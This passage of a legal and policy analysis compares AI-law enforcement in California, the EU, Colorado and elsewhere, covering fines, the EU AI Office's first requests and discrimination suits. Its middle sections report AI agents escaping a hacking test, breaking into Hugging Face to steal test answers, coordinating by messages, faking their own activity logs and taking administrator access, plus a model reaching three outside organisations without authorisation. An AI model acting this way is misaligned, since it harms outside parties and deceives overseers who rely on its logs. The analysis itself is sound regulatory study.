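The Illinois protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably leaves out an engineer who cleans training data and notices that a filter has removed most of the writing by one group. The Act doesn't list retaliation among the violations it punishes with fines, and it gives nobody a right to sue. An employee fired for speaking up would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which also protects people outside the covered group.

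## What regulators and courts have enforced

A developer that breaches one of the three duties might have to pay a fine, change its practices or withdraw a product. Hardly any developer has had to do so under the new AI laws, partly because they are so recent. Most enforcement so far has relied on older consumer protection and discrimination laws.

### Fines and the chance of paying them

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, against 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for general-purpose models in the EU. For a company with a turnover of 500 million, roughly the size at which SB 53's main duties begin, $1 million is 0.2% of turnover, while the EU's 3% comes to 15 million. The gap widens as companies grow. (The table treats a dollar and a euro as equal.)

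| Annual turnover | SB 53 maximum for one violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 million (0.2%) | 15 million (3%) |
| 5 billion | 1 million (0.02%) | 150 million (3%) |
| 50 billion | 1 million (0.002%) | 1.5 billion (3%) |

A fine deters a company only if it expects to pay. In the standard model, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule when

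$$G > p \times F,$$

where $G$ is what it gains, $F$ is the fine and $p$ is the chance of having to pay it. For duties that apply inside an AI company, $p$ has several parts. Suppose a developer skips a safety test. An outsider has a 30% chance of finding out, a 50% chance of proving it and a 70% chance of defending the fine on appeal, so $p$ is $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7$, or about 0.1.

If the company has a turnover of 50 billion and saves 5 million by skipping the test, the expected penalty is about 100,000 under SB 53 and 150 million in the EU. Skipping the test in California would save the company money even if it were certain to pay the penalty, while a 1-in-300 chance of paying the maximum in the EU would be enough to deter it.

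This comparison overstates the likely penalties in the EU, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. In 2023, for example, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of its turnover, under a law that allowed up to 4%. The comparison also slightly understates what a company risks in California, where one course of conduct can include several violations and a company may lose customers as well as paying the fine.

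The chance of detecting a violation varies widely by duty. The Midas Project could make the allegations that Forlini reported in September just by reading OpenAI's system cards. But poor monitoring of an internal test can stay hidden even from the developer. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face when Hugging Face told it.

### The AI Office's first requests

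On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained powers that include demanding documents, accessing models to evaluate them, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Office can restrict a model's sale and fine a company just for refusing an information request. The power to fine companies for refusing avoids the main weakness of New York City's Local Law 144, under which nobody can tell what an employer's silence means.

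The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for everyone there who works on AI safety. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so the unit has about one evaluator per company. Tests can also take months to build, and the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on a single test network. The AI Office will probably have to use its power to appoint outside experts to evaluate models.

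The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

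Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to the news outlet Euractiv that week but did not name the companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Bias was not among the topics, which is unsurprising because Article 10's bias requirements cover only high-risk systems.

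In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of the Euronews report, adds that one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

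The EU's AI Office had announced no fines by early December. On its website, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says the office will continue them. This is reasonable for a small office that needs the companies' expertise, but it does little to make fines more likely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in these first months will determine whether companies take the code of practice seriously.

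### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Office may lack power over the incidents it is asking about. The models attacked outsiders while their developers were testing them, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The case against the Commission rests on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. The Act still covers testing in real-world conditions, but it uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to reach the internet.

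However, Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Stan also reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling a version of Sol in Europe, it would have more difficulty invoking the exclusion.

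The Commission's reading seems somewhat better when the developer intends to sell the model, but the exclusion is plainly worded and a court could rule either way. If the Commission loses, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use and never have to stress-test it under EU law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that agents running on those models used a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They left one another messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

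SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The statute lists four kinds of incident, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives part of the definition.

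| Reportable incident | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known theft or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as $1 billion of damage | Far less damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs during a hacking test |

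The first three clearly don't fit. The fourth is arguable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive the company. Even if it fits, an official would have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, but under it a developer doesn't have to tell the state when hundreds of agents escape from a laboratory and attack another company.

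The reporting rule is separate from SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, so a developer can breach that duty in an incident it doesn't have to report. But without a report, the state is less likely to find the breach. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers it gave access to, including the evaluation group METR. Those researchers agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their access covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

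State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An auditor might well have noticed weak monitoring, but the audit duty would have begun only in 2026, so the first audit might not have come in time. (Wiener was running for Congress when he said this.)

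OpenAI had opposed both bills. In August it asked for a stronger SB 53 that would require companies to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins, and to strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but added that the safeguards might be needed anyway. A revenue threshold would address much of this concern.

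### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. Blocking a road or polluting a river can be a public nuisance.

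The complaint's account of the testing is specific. OpenAI allegedly:

- removed safeguards from experimental models that it knew could behave destructively and deceptively;
- ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers;
- failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept tests under strict control.

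The attack lasted about two and a half days. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The complaint also reports that the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Removing safeguards is normal in tests of what a model can do. The stronger allegations are that the test environment was too weak for such models and that nobody was watching closely enough.

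OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told reporters that the company takes misalignment seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The point about other laboratories could matter legally if a court compares OpenAI with its few rivals. It is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI told them. The company's cooperation is also in dispute. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

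### What the older laws can do

A deception claim doesn't require an official standard for stress tests. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests constantly and it didn't, the state can win without proving how much monitoring is enough. SB 53 may help because it requires developers to publish promises that a prosecutor can later compare with their conduct. The "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law also lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law.

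The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At up to $2,500 per violation, the 80 losses of control would bring a maximum of $200,000. If the court instead counted each person who had read misleading assurances, a million Californian readers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of a surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The old law could therefore expose developers to much larger or much smaller penalties than SB 53.

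The nuisance claim is less predictable. Californian courts held paint makers liable in nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought nuisance law did not fit the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could also argue that there is no nuisance left to abate. It says it has strengthened the security of its tests at great cost, and it paused some internal work on its Astra model until better controls were in place. The state would reply that further attacks came to light after July.

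An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than any penalty. But a judge would have to write that order, perhaps years after the events, and other developers would have to guess whether it applied to them. Businesses can reasonably complain that this gives them less warning than a statute would.

Florida had already sued OpenAI under general law in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names the chief executive as a defendant. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, such as encouragement of self-harm, rather than models that escape.

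A private suit comes closer to testing a duty to understand. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes frontier models as "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and argues that the companies therefore can't protect the public from them. The companies will have trouble denying that they don't fully understand their models, because several of their leaders have said so. But the groups must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes do this by showing that it spent resources responding to the defendant's conduct. If the groups win, the judge will have to decide what it would take to understand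 a model well enough, which no legislature has done.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act came closest to making developers responsible for biased results. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected attribute. A developer that supplied the required documentation was presumed to have used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

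Governor Jared Polis publicly expressed misgivings when he signed Colorado's AI Act, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI challenged the act in federal court before the new start date, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

xAI relied mainly on the First Amendment. Deciding what a model says is a form of expression, on this view, and a duty to avoid unequal effects would make xAI change its model Grok's answers to suit the state's opinions about fairness. The Justice Department added an equal-protection argument. A company that is liable for statistical gaps between groups will be tempted to treat people differently by race or sex in order to close them. The act also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, so it seemed to permit unequal treatment in one direction.

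Colorado had answers to both arguments. The act regulated decisions on jobs, loans and housing, and courts have long let states regulate discrimination in such decisions as conduct, even when a company carries it out through words or numbers. Reasonable care could also mean testing a tool and choosing a less discriminatory version that applies the same rule to every applicant. The free-speech argument looks weak for a credit score and stronger for a chatbot. The exemption for diversity was probably the act's most vulnerable part, but a court could have struck it down and left the rest in force.

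The court granted a stay in April 2026, and in May the legislature replaced the act with the current documentation law before any judge had decided these issues. Because the duty of reasonable care never took effect, nobody knows how much bias testing a Colorado court would have considered reasonable, or whether the presumption would have made paperwork enough to meet the duty.

### Federal action against state laws

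In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump had singled out Colorado's act, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, and threatened some of those states' federal broadband money. It is hard to say how much the order contributed to the act's repeal, because businesses and the governor had wanted changes since 2024.

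An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, but it has repeatedly declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the yearly defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and the provision did not become law. Barmann notes that a comprehensive federal bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in November 2026.

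Removing the duties that California, New York and Illinois place on frontier developers before Congress agrees on a replacement would leave nothing specific in their place. Supporters of a single federal rule have a fair point that a model is the same in every state and that fifty sets of duties would be wasteful, but the duties in these three states are fairly similar.

General laws are less exposed to this campaign because they don't single out AI, and the attorneys general specifically defended their power to apply existing laws to AI. xAI has also challenged California's data-disclosure law. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes a filing in which the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." That objection has no obvious equivalent against a ban on lying to customers.

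### Discrimination law and AI tools

The clearest enforcement of anything like the three duties came from Massachusetts, where the student lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million over its use of AI models to decide on loans. The state had no statute on any of these duties for AI developers and relied on ordinary consumer-protection and fair-lending law. It alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects, had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions, and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The allegations concern stress-testing, data and explanation, respectively.

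One of the disputed inputs was the average default rate at an applicant's college. A model that uses this rate penalizes applicants for other people's defaults. A graduate of a college with a 12% default rate gets a worse score than a graduate with the same income and debts from a college with a 3% rate. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, the input works as a proxy for race. Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card.

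Earnest's settlement requires it to test its models, keep records of them and report to the attorney general. None of the new American AI laws requires this much of a lender. But because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations, and other lenders have no decision to cite on how much testing is enough.

In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. The test worked because the software used age itself rather than a proxy.

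In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot shoplifters without checking its accuracy, and that false matches were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for five years. It also agreed to delete the images and any models built from them, and losing a model can cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine.

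Most of these cases were against companies that used a tool in their own business. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, may determine whether job applicants can also sue the developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of the screening to Workday, which would make Workday their agent and liable under the same laws as they are.

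In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its tools turned down 1.1 billion applications during the period, so the group could be enormous. The ruling only covered who may join, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated. To show discrimination, the applicants need data on how the tools scored people of different ages. The court can order Workday to hand over that data, a power that auditors under Local Law 144 don't have.

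These cases depend heavily on disparate-impact law, which federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing since the president's April 2025 order. States can evidently continue without the federal agencies, since the Earnest settlement came three months after the order. Private plaintiffs can continue too, though few applicants are as persistent as Mobley.
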